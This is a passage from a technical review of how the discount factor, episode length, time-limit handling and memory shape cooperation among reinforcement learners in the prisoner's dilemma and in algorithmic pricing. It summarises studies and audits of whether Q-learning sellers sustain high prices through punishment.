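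In recent parameter sweeps, a high γ mostly goes with more cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a map of cooperation between two Q-learners across many combinations of α and γ. The payoffs are T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, which put the γ threshold for win-stay, lose-shift at 0.2. Cooperation is high when learning is slow and γ is high, and win-stay, lose-shift sustains it. When learning is fast, the players end up defecting.

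The map also shows moderate cooperation where learning is slow and γ is low. Retaliation cannot explain this cooperation when γ is below 1/6, because no strategy sustains steady cooperation there with these payoffs. Geng and colleagues describe one mechanism that needs neither memory nor foresight. Two identical learners without memory start with optimistic estimates and rarely explore. While both prefer cooperation, they seldom update their estimate for defecting. If that estimate does exceed the one for cooperating, both defect, earn nothing, and quickly lower it again.

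This can happen in the donation game whenever ε is below 1 − √(c/b), whatever the value of γ. With b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the learners prefer cooperation about 99 percent of the time, although defecting would give a higher payoff in every round. A high rate of cooperation is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity. An experimenter can test for reciprocity by looking at the preferred action in each of the four states, or by forcing one agent to defect and watching how the other responds.

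Three other studies from 2026 place the agents on a square grid, where each plays against its four neighbours, and add a reputation that rises with cooperation and falls with defection. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define an agent's state as the number of cooperators in its neighbourhood. The better its neighbours' reputation, the more their average payoff counts toward its own reward. Cooperation emerged only with a low learning rate and a high γ. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and γ from 0.1 to 0.9 and found the same general pattern. The pattern was weaker when agents with a poor reputation explored more and also gained more reputation from cooperating, because cooperation was then high across the whole range.

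Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, found an exception in which cooperation on their grid was highest at an intermediate γ and low again very close to 1. In one comparison, clusters of cooperators were small and fragmented at γ = 0.6, large and connected at 0.9, and unable to grow at 1. The researchers attribute the decline to expectations about the distant future outweighing the immediate advantage of a good reputation. This resembles the shrinking relative difference in the table above, though they did not measure the agents' estimates to test it. Their run at exactly γ = 1 also has the simpler problem that an endless game with positive rewards has no finite return without discounting, so the estimates keep growing instead of converging.

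The other two grid studies do not contradict this result. Li and colleagues tested γ only up to 0.9, where cooperation was also strong in the study with the exception. Zhao and colleagues went up to 0.98 but used a different state and reward.

The grid studies are also weaker evidence about reciprocity than the two-player map. In the models of Li and colleagues and of Du, Li and colleagues, an agent's state contains only its own last move, so it cannot respond directly to a neighbour's defection. Reputation is part of its reward and carries over between rounds, so cooperating now raises its later reward even if no neighbour reacts. A higher γ gives more weight to this delayed reward, so it can increase cooperation without reciprocity between partners.

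## The prisoner's dilemma in episodes of fixed length

The thresholds so far apply to games without a known last round, but reinforcement learning code usually divides training into episodes of fixed length. An episode stops either because the game is over or because the programmer resets the environment for convenience, even though the task could continue. The difference matters for cooperation because a learner that treats a reset as the end of the game ignores the later rounds in which its partner could retaliate.

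### Ten rounds with a known end

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no discounting, and a partner that always plays grim trigger. If the agent first defects in round m and keeps defecting, it earns 3 in each earlier round, 5 in round m and 1 in each later round, for a total of 2m + 12.

| First defection | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
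| **Agent's total** | 14 | 22 | 30 | 32 | 30 |

The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when the partner can no longer punish the defection.

If the partner reasons the same way and also defects in round ten, the agent's plan earns only 28 points, while defecting from round nine onward earns 30. The partner's best reply is then to defect from round eight. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, call such plans threshold strategies. A player using one plays grim trigger up to a set round, then always defects. The best reply to a threshold of m is a threshold of m−1, so if players keep switching to the best reply, the first defection moves back to round one. Each player then earns 10 points instead of the 30 from cooperating in every round.

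Game theorists get the same result by backward induction, which starts from the last round. In round ten no future remains, so both players defect whatever has happened before. The move in round nine therefore cannot influence round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and so on back to round one. A slightly different argument rules out cooperation in every equilibrium, including those that rest on threats a player would not want to carry out. In the last round in which either player would cooperate, that player gains immediately by defecting instead and loses nothing later, because the partner was going to defect in all later rounds anyway.

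Neither argument depends on the discount factor. Setting γ to 1 does not help, because the last round has no later round for γ to give weight to. The result requires the one-round game to have a single equilibrium, as Garrido-Merchán notes. If it had two, players could reward cooperation in round nine by choosing the better equilibrium in round ten.

Two Q-learners could work through the same steps if their state included the number of rounds left, since each would then have separate estimates for round ten. Against a cooperative partner, defecting in round ten is worth 5 and cooperating 3. Once the partner defects in round ten too, defecting in round nine is worth 6 and cooperating 4. Once the partner defects from round two onward, defecting in round one is worth 14 and cooperating 12. The difference is always 2, but it becomes a smaller share of the total, and each step becomes profitable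 only after the partner has taken the previous one. Cooperation should therefore unravel quickly at the end of the episode and more slowly toward the start.

### Why players might still cooperate

People often cooperate in games with a known end, and theorists have offered several explanations. Kreps and colleagues showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that uncertainty about a partner's options, motivation or behaviour can be enough. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Over ten rounds, the agent's expected totals are:

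Grim trigger: 30p + 9(1−p)

Always defect: 14p + 10(1−p)

Grim trigger does better when p exceeds 1/17, or about 6 percent, so even a small chance of meeting a reciprocator makes it worthwhile to start by cooperating. That chance also gives a purely self-interested partner a reason to act like a reciprocator, because its first defection would show that it isn't one and end the other player's cooperation. This reason weakens as the episode nears its end, because there is less future cooperation to lose.

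Roy Radner's explanation, which Embrey and colleagues summarise, relaxes the definition of equilibrium. In an approximate equilibrium, players are satisfied with a payoff close to the best available one. Two grim-trigger players each earn 30 in ten rounds, and either could earn 32 by defecting alone in the last round, a gain of 0.2 per round. In a hundred-round game, the gain would be 0.02 per round. If players ignore such small gains, they can cooperate throughout. The explanation fits agents that compare whole plans by their total scores, because noise can easily hide a difference of 2 points in a total of 300. It fits less well for a Q-learner that observes the round number, because that learner compares 5 with 3 in the last round however long the game has been.

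### Fixed and random endings in experiments with people

A higher continuation probability makes a game longer on average, so an experiment that varies only this probability cannot show whether people respond to the possibility of retaliation or to the number of rounds. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) separated these two effects. In half of the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round determined whether the game continued, with a probability of 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, students played games of exactly two or four rounds, the expected lengths of the random games. The 390 participants earned money in proportion to their points and never played two games with the same partner. The table shows the percentage who cooperated in each round, excluding the first three games of each treatment, when people were still learning.

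| Game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | | |
| Random, two rounds expected | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Exactly four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Random, four rounds expected | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |

In the last round of the four-round game, cooperation was about as rare as in single-round games, where it was 9 to 10 percent. The games of fixed length also had less cooperation in round one, so players seem to have anticipated the end.

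Dal Bó also compared two payoff tables at a continuation probability of 1/2. The grim-trigger threshold was 0.54 for the first table, with payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, and 0.45 for the second, with payoffs of 100, 75, 45 and 10. Both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds with the first table and 19 percent with the second. The threshold thus helped predict behaviour, but even when the continuation probability exceeded it, most rounds did not produce mutual cooperation.

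Players can cooperate about equally often at the start of a game whether its ending is fixed or random. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) compared games of exactly eight rounds with games that continued after each round with probability 7/8, using payoffs they expected to produce much cooperation in both. Just over 80 percent of experienced players cooperated in round one under either rule. In round eight, fewer than 20 percent cooperated in the fixed game, while cooperation stayed high in the random one.

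The researchers also asked players how likely their partner was to cooperate. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, the average estimate for round eight was below 60 percent in the fixed game and above 95 percent in the random one. Players in the fixed game expected cooperation to collapse but underestimated the decline. Among pairs that had always cooperated, their estimates of cooperation in round seven were 13 percentage points too high. Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such small errors can slow unravelling considerably, because a player who expects one more round of cooperation has less reason to defect early.

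In an experiment by Embrey and colleagues, participants played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds. In the eight-round games with the more favourable payoffs, cooperation in the last round fell with experience, and the fall spread slowly to earlier rounds. Meanwhile, cooperation in round one rose to nearly 90 percent. Players were learning to use threshold strategies, so they made fewer stray defections early on even as they planned their first defection for an earlier round. An average over all rounds mixes these two trends, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether experience increases or reduces cooperation.

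Round-one cooperation was also more common in longer fixed games. A common explanation is that people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues propose another, based on how likely a partner must be to play grim trigger before grim trigger earns more than always defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is 1/(2H−3) for a game of H rounds, or 1/5 for four rounds and 1/17 for ten. It falls because a longer game increases what mutual cooperation can earn, while a grim-trigger player still loses only one round's payoff against a defector. To test this explanation, the researchers compared eight rounds at payoffs unfavourable to cooperation with four rounds at favourable ones, chosen so that the threshold was about 40 percent in both. Round-one cooperation was similar, although the eight-round game required twice as many steps of backward reasoning.

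Experiments comparing random endings with fixed ones have had mixed results. The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reports that experienced players of a trust game trusted each other more under a random ending. In a public goods experiment, contributions were no higher under a random ending, though they fell more sharply by the end of the fixed games. Another study found no difference in average cooperation, but its participants played only one repeated game.

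Experience also matters when games end at random. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 participants from 15 papers. In a participant's first repeated game, raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increased predicted round-one cooperation by about 14 percentage points, but by the fifteenth game the increase was 61 points. An experimenter who measured only early games would underestimate the effect of the horizon, and so could one who tested a learning agent early in training.

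### Real and artificial time limits

People in a laboratory know whether a game has four rounds, but a reinforcement learner has this information only if it is in its input or memory. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) recommend including the time remaining in the agent's input if the time limit is part of the task. If the limit is used only for training, they recommend that the learner bootstrap where the episode is cut off, as it does after any other step.

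After each step, the learner moves its estimate toward a target. Let r be the reward, s′ the next state, v the learner's value estimate, and k the number of steps remaining. For a real time limit, the target is:

- r, if the episode has ended for any reason, including the time limit
- r + γ v(s′, k), otherwise

For an artificial time limit, it is:

- r, if the task itself has ended
- r + γ v(s′), otherwise, including at the time limit

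In Q-learning, v(s′) is the highest action estimate for s′. A termination is an end after which nothing follows, and a truncation is a cut made only for training. A common mistake is to set the target to r alone at every cut while also leaving k out of the input. The target for the same state then includes future rewards only some of the time, and the estimate settles at an average that is wrong in both cases.

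One of the paper's examples is much like the last round of the dilemma. An agent can stay in a safe state for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 at once but −1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the very last step, just as the best plan against grim trigger is to defect in round ten. An agent that can't tell which step it is on cannot carry out this plan, so its best option is to stay in the safe state.

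In another experiment, Pardo and colleagues trained a Q-learner on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move cost 1, staying put cost nothing, and episodes lasted at most three steps. The learner without a clock reached the time limit on a third of its moves between cells not next to a goal, so its estimate for such a cell was

v(s) = −1 + (2/3) γ v(best neighbouring cell).

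At γ = 0.99, the learner multiplies the neighbouring cell's value by 0.66. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49, so the learner values a cell two moves away at about 31, even when only one step remains and the goal is out of reach. This learner always headed for the nearest goal. When its input included the remaining time, it learned to stay put if it could not reach a goal in time. A learner that bootstrapped when the episode was cut off learned the best policy for unlimited time, which was always to go for the more valuable goal.

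The deep learning experiments used PPO, a method for training neural-network policies, and included Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward. In 300-step episodes, the robot that received the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This policy works well for a 300-step task but badly for a robot that must keep going. A robot trained in 200-step episodes with bootstrapping at the time limit learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) later confirmed the benefit of bootstrapping with a different algorithm and found the largest gains for simulated bodies that often reached the time limit.

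*rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) describes a library for computing training targets that takes separate flags for termination and truncation. Both flags keep rewards from one episode out of the previous episode's targets. After a termination, the library sets the value of the future to zero. After a truncation, it uses a continuation value that the calling program must supply, because the next state in the data already belongs to a new episode. A programmer can still get the targets wrong by setting the wrong flag or supplying the wrong value.

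### What a hidden clock does to the dilemma

Suppose two Q-learners with one round of memory play episodes of H rounds. Their input does not include the round number, and the code treats the last round as a termination. (Pardo and colleagues write T for the episode length, but here T is the temptation payoff.) If a fraction 1/H of the visits to each state fall in the last round, the average target is

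r + γ(1−1/H) max Q(s′, ·).

The learner acts roughly as if its discount factor were γ(1−1/H). A random ending with a continuation probability of 1−1/H gives the same effective discount factor, and the factor of 0.66 in the grid experiment corresponds to H = 3. For γ = 0.99, the table compares γ(1−1/H) with the thresholds of 1/2 for grim trigger and 2/3 for tit-for-tat.

| Rounds per episode | γ(1−1/H) | Effective horizon | Grim trigger (1/2) | Tit-for-tat (2/3) |
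|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.495 | 2.0 | just below | below |
| 3 | 0.660 | 2.9 | above | just below |
| 4 | 0.743 | 3.9 | above | above |
| 10 | 0.891 | 9.2 | above | above |
| 100 | 0.980 | 50 | above | above |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 91 | above | above |

In matrix games, only very short episodes push the discount factor below a threshold. The effect is larger when encounters are many steps apart. At γ = 0.99 with encounters every 50 steps, a hidden clock in 100-step episodes lowers the discount factor per encounter from 0.605, enough for grim trigger, to about 0.37, too low for either strategy.

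The formula is a constant-hazard approximation. It assumes that the episode is equally likely to end after every round, whereas the true chance is zero before the last round and one in it. The error depends on when the agent visits each state. Pardo and colleagues point out that the starting state is the last state on 1/H of visits if the agent never leaves it, and is never the last if the agent always leaves. In a ten-round dilemma, the first round has no previous moves, so steady cooperators are in state CC only in rounds two to ten. One visit in nine is then the last, which gives 0.88 instead of 0.891. The approximation breaks down in a two-round game, because a learner with any previous moves in its input must be in the last round and can therefore tell which round it is in.

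The result also depends on how the agent learns. Without discounting, a bootstrapping learner in a ten-round game values steady cooperation at about 3 × 10 = 30 in every round, as though the whole game were still ahead. It therefore estimates that defecting lowers its total by 16, which is true only in round one. A Monte Carlo method avoids this error because it waits for the episode's actual total. If such a learner occasionally tries defecting against grim trigger, the change in its total ranges from −16 in round one to +2 in round ten. Because it cannot tell the rounds apart, it learns from the average change, which is −7, or 3 − H for an episode of H rounds. Cooperation therefore gives this learner a higher total on average only in episodes of more than three rounds, while the constant-hazard formula at γ = 1 gives a break-even point of two.

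Hiding the time step from the agents can preserve cooperation that backward induction would otherwise remove. Either agent could gain by defecting only in round ten, but neither can learn a policy that treats round ten differently from round five. This no longer holds if the agents can work out the time in another way. A recurrent network may learn to count rounds, and Pardo and colleagues note that ordinary observations, such as how far a robot has travelled, can give clues to the time. An experimenter who wants an uncertain ending should therefore draw the episode length at random instead of relying on the agent's lack of memory.

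If the dilemma is meant to continue indefinitely, bootstrapping where an episode is cut off restores the discount factor to γ at any episode length. The learner then credits a defection in the last round with the estimated value of the next state, including any punishment it expects there. It must learn that estimate from earlier rounds in which it defected and its partner retaliated. Very short episodes contain few examples of retaliation and none of a long punishment.

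Resets also restore cooperation between grim-trigger players after an accidental defection, an effect that bootstrapping does not remove. At an exploration rate of 0.01, about 90 percent of ten-round episodes contain no such accident. In one very long episode, the same players would both defect most of the time. Shortening episodes may therefore raise the measured rate of cooperation even though it weakens the incentive to cooperate.

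These figures are calculations, since the experiments on time limits involved only a single agent. A direct test would keep γ at 0.99 and vary the episode length under three conditions. If the agents' input includes the round number, defection should begin in the last round and spread backward. If the round number is hidden and the time limit is treated as a termination, cooperation should become possible at around three or four rounds. If the round number is hidden and the agents bootstrap at the time limit, the incentive to cooperate should not depend on the episode length, although the speed of learning might.

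### Four limits that are easy to confuse

Training code contains four numbers that all seem to describe how far an agent looks ahead or back.

| Setting | What it limits | Does it change the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | The weight of later rewards | Yes |
| Episode length | The number of steps before a reset | Yes, if the end is real or the code treats it as real; no, if the learner bootstraps at the cut |
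| Rollout window | The number of steps collected for one update | No, if the learner bootstraps at the edge |
| Memory length | How much of the past the policy can use | No, but it limits the available strategies |

The rollout window, the least familiar of these, is a short stretch of experience that many methods collect before updating the network and continuing from where they stopped. Zehnder gives 128 steps as a typical window for PPO. A window can contain several short episodes or a small part of a long one. Reaching its edge does not end an episode, so the library includes the estimated value of the state just beyond the edge.

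Suppose an agent trains on windows of 20 steps and its partner retaliates 50 steps after a defection, so no window contains both events. With γ = 0.999, the retaliation still counts almost fully in the objective, but the agent can connect it to the defection only through its value estimates at the edges of the windows. If these estimates are poor, the agent may keep defecting even though its discount factor is high enough for cooperation. Raising γ would not fix this, but a longer window or better value estimates might.

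An agent with one round of memory and γ = 0.99 can respond only to the previous round, yet it gives weight to about a hundred rounds ahead. A longer memory does not make it more patient, but allows more kinds of retaliation, such as punishing for two rounds instead of one. It may also let the agent count rounds. If the episode really ends after a fixed number of rounds, an agent that can remember ten rounds can learn which one is last. Adding memory to a pair of cooperating agents could therefore start the unravelling of cooperation that their inability to track the round number had prevented.

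## Pricing algorithms trained with different discount factors

Two sellers of similar products face a social dilemma. Each can earn more by undercutting the other, but if both do so, both earn less than if they had kept their prices high. Cooperation between the sellers means high prices, which are bad for buyers. Economists call it collusion when the threat of retaliation keeps sellers from undercutting each other, and how well that threat deters them should depend on the discount factor γ. Cooperation can also be partial, because the sellers can settle on any price between the competitive and monopoly levels.

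### The pricing game and its thresholds

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two Q-learners repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each unit costs 1 to supply. Buyers favour the cheaper product, but the products differ, so the more expensive one keeps some customers. If the game lasted one period, both sellers would charge 1.473 in equilibrium and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925 and earn 0.337 on each.

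The agents choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. An agent's state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states and 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each state. The baseline discount factor, γ, is 0.95. The agents choose prices at random at first and explore less over time. A session ends when neither agent's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods.

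The researchers measure cooperation by the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. At the baseline, it averages 0.85.

The thresholds for cooperation can be calculated from the demand formula. If its rival charges 1.925, a seller earns the most, 0.412, by charging about 1.66. So T = 0.412, R = 0.337 and P = 0.223, and the threshold for grim trigger, here a permanent return to the competitive price, is 0.075/0.189, or about 0.4. Lower prices are easier to sustain. The table gives the thresholds for four prices that both sellers might charge, ignoring the restriction to 15 prices. The last column assumes a milder punishment, in which both sellers charge the competitive price for one period and then return to the original price.

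| Common price | Profit gain | γ needed with grim trigger | γ needed with one period of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1.70 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 1.80 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 1.925 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

When both sellers price just above the competitive level, each would gain almost nothing by undercutting, but both earn clearly more than they would at the competitive price. Even impatient sellers could therefore sustain some cooperation. In theory, lowering the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.4 need not reduce profits, and at 0.35 the sellers could still keep more than 90 percent of the possible gain from cooperation.

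### What happened when γ fell

As Calvano and colleagues lowered γ, the learners' profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 percent to 16 percent at γ = 0.35. The decline began well before γ reached the grim-trigger threshold of about 0.4. A gain of 16 percent is close to nothing on this price grid, since two sellers that rounded the competitive price up to the next available one would already gain about 12 percent.

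Milder punishments explain part of this gap, because they require more patience. But according to the table, even a punishment of one period at the competitive price would sustain a gain of 0.91 at γ = 0.36. Cooperative equilibria were therefore available to the learners at γ = 0.35, but the learners either failed to learn them or learned punishments even weaker than the one in the last column.

Below 0.35, the profit gain rose again slightly, although a less patient seller has less reason to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues suggest that this happens because γ also changes the effective speed of learning. Suppose an agent earns a steady profit π, so that its estimate has settled at Q = π/(1−γ). The next update gives

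(1−α)Q + α(π + γQ).

The latest profit contributes απ to this sum, or α(1−γ) of the whole estimate. With the experiment's learning rate of α = 0.15, this share is 0.75 percent at γ = 0.95, 9.75 percent at γ = 0.35 and 15 percent at γ = 0. An impatient agent therefore revises its estimates much faster relative to their size. While the rival still sets many prices at random, these fast revisions make the estimates erratic, and the agent may fail to learn that undercutting is profitable.

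The same effect could have contributed to the main decline, since fast learning was also associated with defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Calvano and colleagues kept α fixed in this sweep, so varying γ changed both patience and learning speed. A sweep that held α(1−γ) constant would help separate their effects. At γ = 0.35, this would require an α of about 0.012 instead of 0.15.

The profit gain also declined when γ was very close to 1. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of Q-learning at such values. Their explanation is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, where the relative differences between value estimates shrink as γ approaches 1.

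As a control, the researchers removed the agents' memory of past prices, which left them unable to retaliate. The agents' profit gain was then only slightly above what the coarse price grid alone would produce. In this setting, high prices required both memory and a fairly high γ.

A second sweep, by Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, confirms the general pattern. They trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners in nearly the same game, with a price grid that included the exact competitive and monopoly prices.

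| γ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average profit gain** | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.230 | 0.337 | 0.570 | 0.650 |

The gain does not rise again as γ approaches its lowest values, but the rise in the first sweep was small, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested no γ below 0.1. The gain of 0.2 at the low end corresponds to prices one or two steps above the competitive price. Almost all of the increase occurs above γ = 0.5, where grim trigger could already sustain the full monopoly price. More patience evidently helped these learners find or keep high prices that were already feasible.

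Their average at γ = 0.95 is well below the original study's 0.85. One likely reason is that they stopped every run after a million periods, when agents were still picking about 2 percent of prices at random. A different learning algorithm with only five prices gave a similar rise, from −0.03 at γ = 0.1 to 0.56 at γ = 0.9.

### Do the learners punish undercutting?

The obvious explanation for these results is that a patient seller keeps its price high because undercutting would start a price war. Calvano and colleagues tested this by letting the agents settle on strategies, forcing one to undercut for a single period, and then letting both follow their learned strategies again.

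When one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its price too. In pairs that had settled on 1.78, the rival's price fell to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods, and none of the agents learned grim trigger. The forced cut lowered the deviating agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Across learning and exploration rates, profit gains were higher where the rival's price cut was deeper, with a correlation of 0.76.

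Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 newly trained pairs of agents, all with γ = 0.95. They froze the strategies after training so the agents could not adapt during the tests. Their index, which measures prices instead of profits, averaged 0.67. This corresponds to a common price of about 1.775 and a profit gain of about 0.86, which agrees with the original study.

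The punishment-like response appeared again. After a forced undercut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and both agents later returned to their earlier pricing in 98 percent of pairs. The undercut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average, it raised profit by 0.035 at first and reduced discounted profit by 0.208 afterwards.

These averages also show how patience can matter. If the later loss is spread evenly over five periods, the same price war would stop outweighing the immediate gain at a γ of about 0.42. A less patient agent facing the same rival would then do better to undercut. (In practice its rival would have trained with a different partner and might respond differently.)

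But an agent can deviate in many ways besides a single undercut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used dynamic programming to find each agent's best response to its partner's frozen strategy. Switching to that response raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

This gain is too large to come from a single undercut. For a seller that earns 0.322 per period at a common price of 1.775, a 17.5 percent increase would raise average profit to 0.378, more than its share of the monopoly profit. To earn that much, it must exploit its partner repeatedly, as an agent with a low γ can exploit tit-for-tat by alternating between defection and cooperation. Here, however, exploitation is profitable at γ = 0.95. The agents would give up their high prices if they found a better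 plan, without having to value the future more.

Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that in about half of their sessions both agents' prices were best responses along the path that play followed, and that the average loss from imperfect responses was 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two results are compatible. As they read it, the earlier procedure changes one move at a time and assumes that the agent then returns to its learned strategy. That strategy joins the price war that follows an undercut, so undercutting looks unattractive. A seller that also changed its later moves could do much better.

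Differences in training might also matter, because the audit reset the game every 10,000 steps and stopped after two million. The researchers therefore trained five more pairs without resets until their strategies stabilized. The best plan still gained 10.4 percent on average, and a single undercut was unprofitable in all five pairs. Five pairs are too few to estimate the typical gain under the original conditions, but the basic result does not seem to depend on the resets.

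Other parts of the audit are weaker evidence against punishment. When the researchers re-paired frozen agents from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Eschenbaum and Meylahn also re-paired agents and saw the profit gain drop from 0.65 to 0.14. These results show that cooperation depends on the particular pair, but genuine reciprocity can depend on the pair too. Two newly paired agents may each have a sound rule for punishing and forgiving their old partner, yet treat each other's prices as defections.

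The audit also matched each agent with a scripted grim-trigger seller, which started at a high price and permanently stopped cooperating once undercut. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents had undercut it. They had never trained against such a partner and had no chance to learn from it, so the result is better evidence of how poorly their strategies transfer than of what they had learned to expect from their own partners.

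The response to a price increase is harder to interpret. When one agent raised its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led back to the same long-run prices, so high prices would return after almost any disturbance. Random strategies also returned in 70 percent of trials, but they took 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for the trained pairs. Training made recovery faster and more reliable, which helps sellers that explore but does not by itself deter undercutting.

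### High prices from short-sighted learners

Learners that do not play best responses can price high without regard for the future, and some do. In a 2008 study, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak trained Q-learners to choose how much to produce, where producing less raises the market price. Short-sighted agents without memory restricted output even more than far-sighted agents that could respond to past choices. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes later found high prices among Q-learners that cared only about current profit, and also among learners that could not condition on past prices.

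The original team (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) responded in *Algorithmic collusion* by testing when this happens. They call high prices genuine collusion if a scheme of reward and punishment sustains them, and spurious collusion if the agents fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. They simulated two sellers of identical products, with a unit cost of 1 and buyers willing to pay up to 2, and compared two ways for the sellers to explore.

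One group of agents began with neutral estimates and explored at random. Those without memory almost always settled on the lowest price above cost, about 1.07. Those with one period of memory priced competitively when the discount factor γ was low, and obtained more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit when it was high enough. A second group never explored at random, but tried different prices because their initial estimates were optimistic. These agents charged high prices even without memory, and also when γ was close to 0.

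The researchers conclude that random exploration can lead to genuine collusion among patient agents, citing the dependence of prices on γ and the agents' punishment of forced undercuts. The comparison across values of γ is persuasive, because if the agents had merely failed to explore, as the optimistic ones did, prices should have stayed high at low γ too.

Yet dependence on γ does not show that punishment is the cause, because γ changes how the algorithms learn as well as their incentives. Based on their audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe deterrence as incomplete, because it is real against a single undercut but only apparent against the best deviation. They tested only one value of γ, so it remains open whether patient learners come closer to best responses than impatient ones.

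*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains theoretically how high prices can arise without any threat. It studies learners without memory in simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection soon makes cooperation look better to both agents. This effect disappears if the agents explore enough, or if they update their estimates for all actions at once, including those they did not take. A similar mechanism kept memoryless learners cooperating in the donation game.

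Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that agents with one period of memory can also become stuck. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, all profits are positive, and both agents happen to choose the same high price throughout the exploration phase. The estimate for that price rises while the estimates for all other prices stay at zero, so the agents keep charging the high price when exploration ends. They have never tried undercutting, so they never learn that it is profitable. The proof gives a lower bound on the probability of this happening. The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance during exploration can decide which price the agents keep.

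*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reports that *bandit* algorithms, which choose among actions without tracking how the current choice affects a later state, can also arrive at high prices. More trial and error sometimes made this less likely. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists three factors from earlier studies of memoryless Q-learners: little exploration, updates limited to the chosen price, and frequent periods in which both agents choose the same price. None of the three involves patience. An experimenter who sees high prices at a single value of γ therefore cannot tell whether the future matters to the agents, and should at least train them again at γ = 0.

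### When demand rises and falls

Changing demand provides a more precise test of incentives, because the gain from undercutting varies between periods while γ and the learning rate stay the same. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) simulated two sellers with identical products and zero costs, where the cheaper seller serves the whole market. Demand is high or low with equal probability, and both sellers observe it before setting their prices. At price p, buyers want 6−p units when demand is low and 10−p when it is high, so the monopoly prices are 3 and 5, respectively.

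A seller that slightly undercuts its rival roughly doubles its profit for one period, which is worth more in a boom. Suppose both charge 3 at all times. Each then earns 4.5 in a slump and 10.5 in a boom, or 7.5 on average. Undercutting in a boom gains another 10.5 at once. If the punishment is a permanent return to zero profit, it costs 7.5 in every later period, so cooperation requires

10.5 ≤ 7.5γ/(1−γ), or γ ≥ 10.5/18 = 0.583.

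Below this discount factor, the sellers must charge less in booms than in slumps to deter undercutting. Above it, they can charge more in booms, and at about 0.6 or higher they can charge the monopoly price in both. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner derived this pattern in 1986.

Ye trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners at each value of γ from 0.60 to 0.99, in steps of 0.01. At the lower end, the most common result was a constant price of around 0.5, close to the competitive level. Between about 0.70 and 0.85, most pairs charged less in booms than in slumps. At 0.95 and above, the most common result was a constant high price. At γ = 0.96, for example, pairs with constant prices charged an average of 2.66 in both booms and slumps and earned 81 percent of the monopoly profit.

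The lower prices in booms are good evidence that incentives matter. An effect of γ on learning speed would apply in both states of demand and would not obviously lower prices in booms. Learners may discover the gain from undercutting more easily in a boom because it is larger, but that would still be a short-sighted response to incentives.

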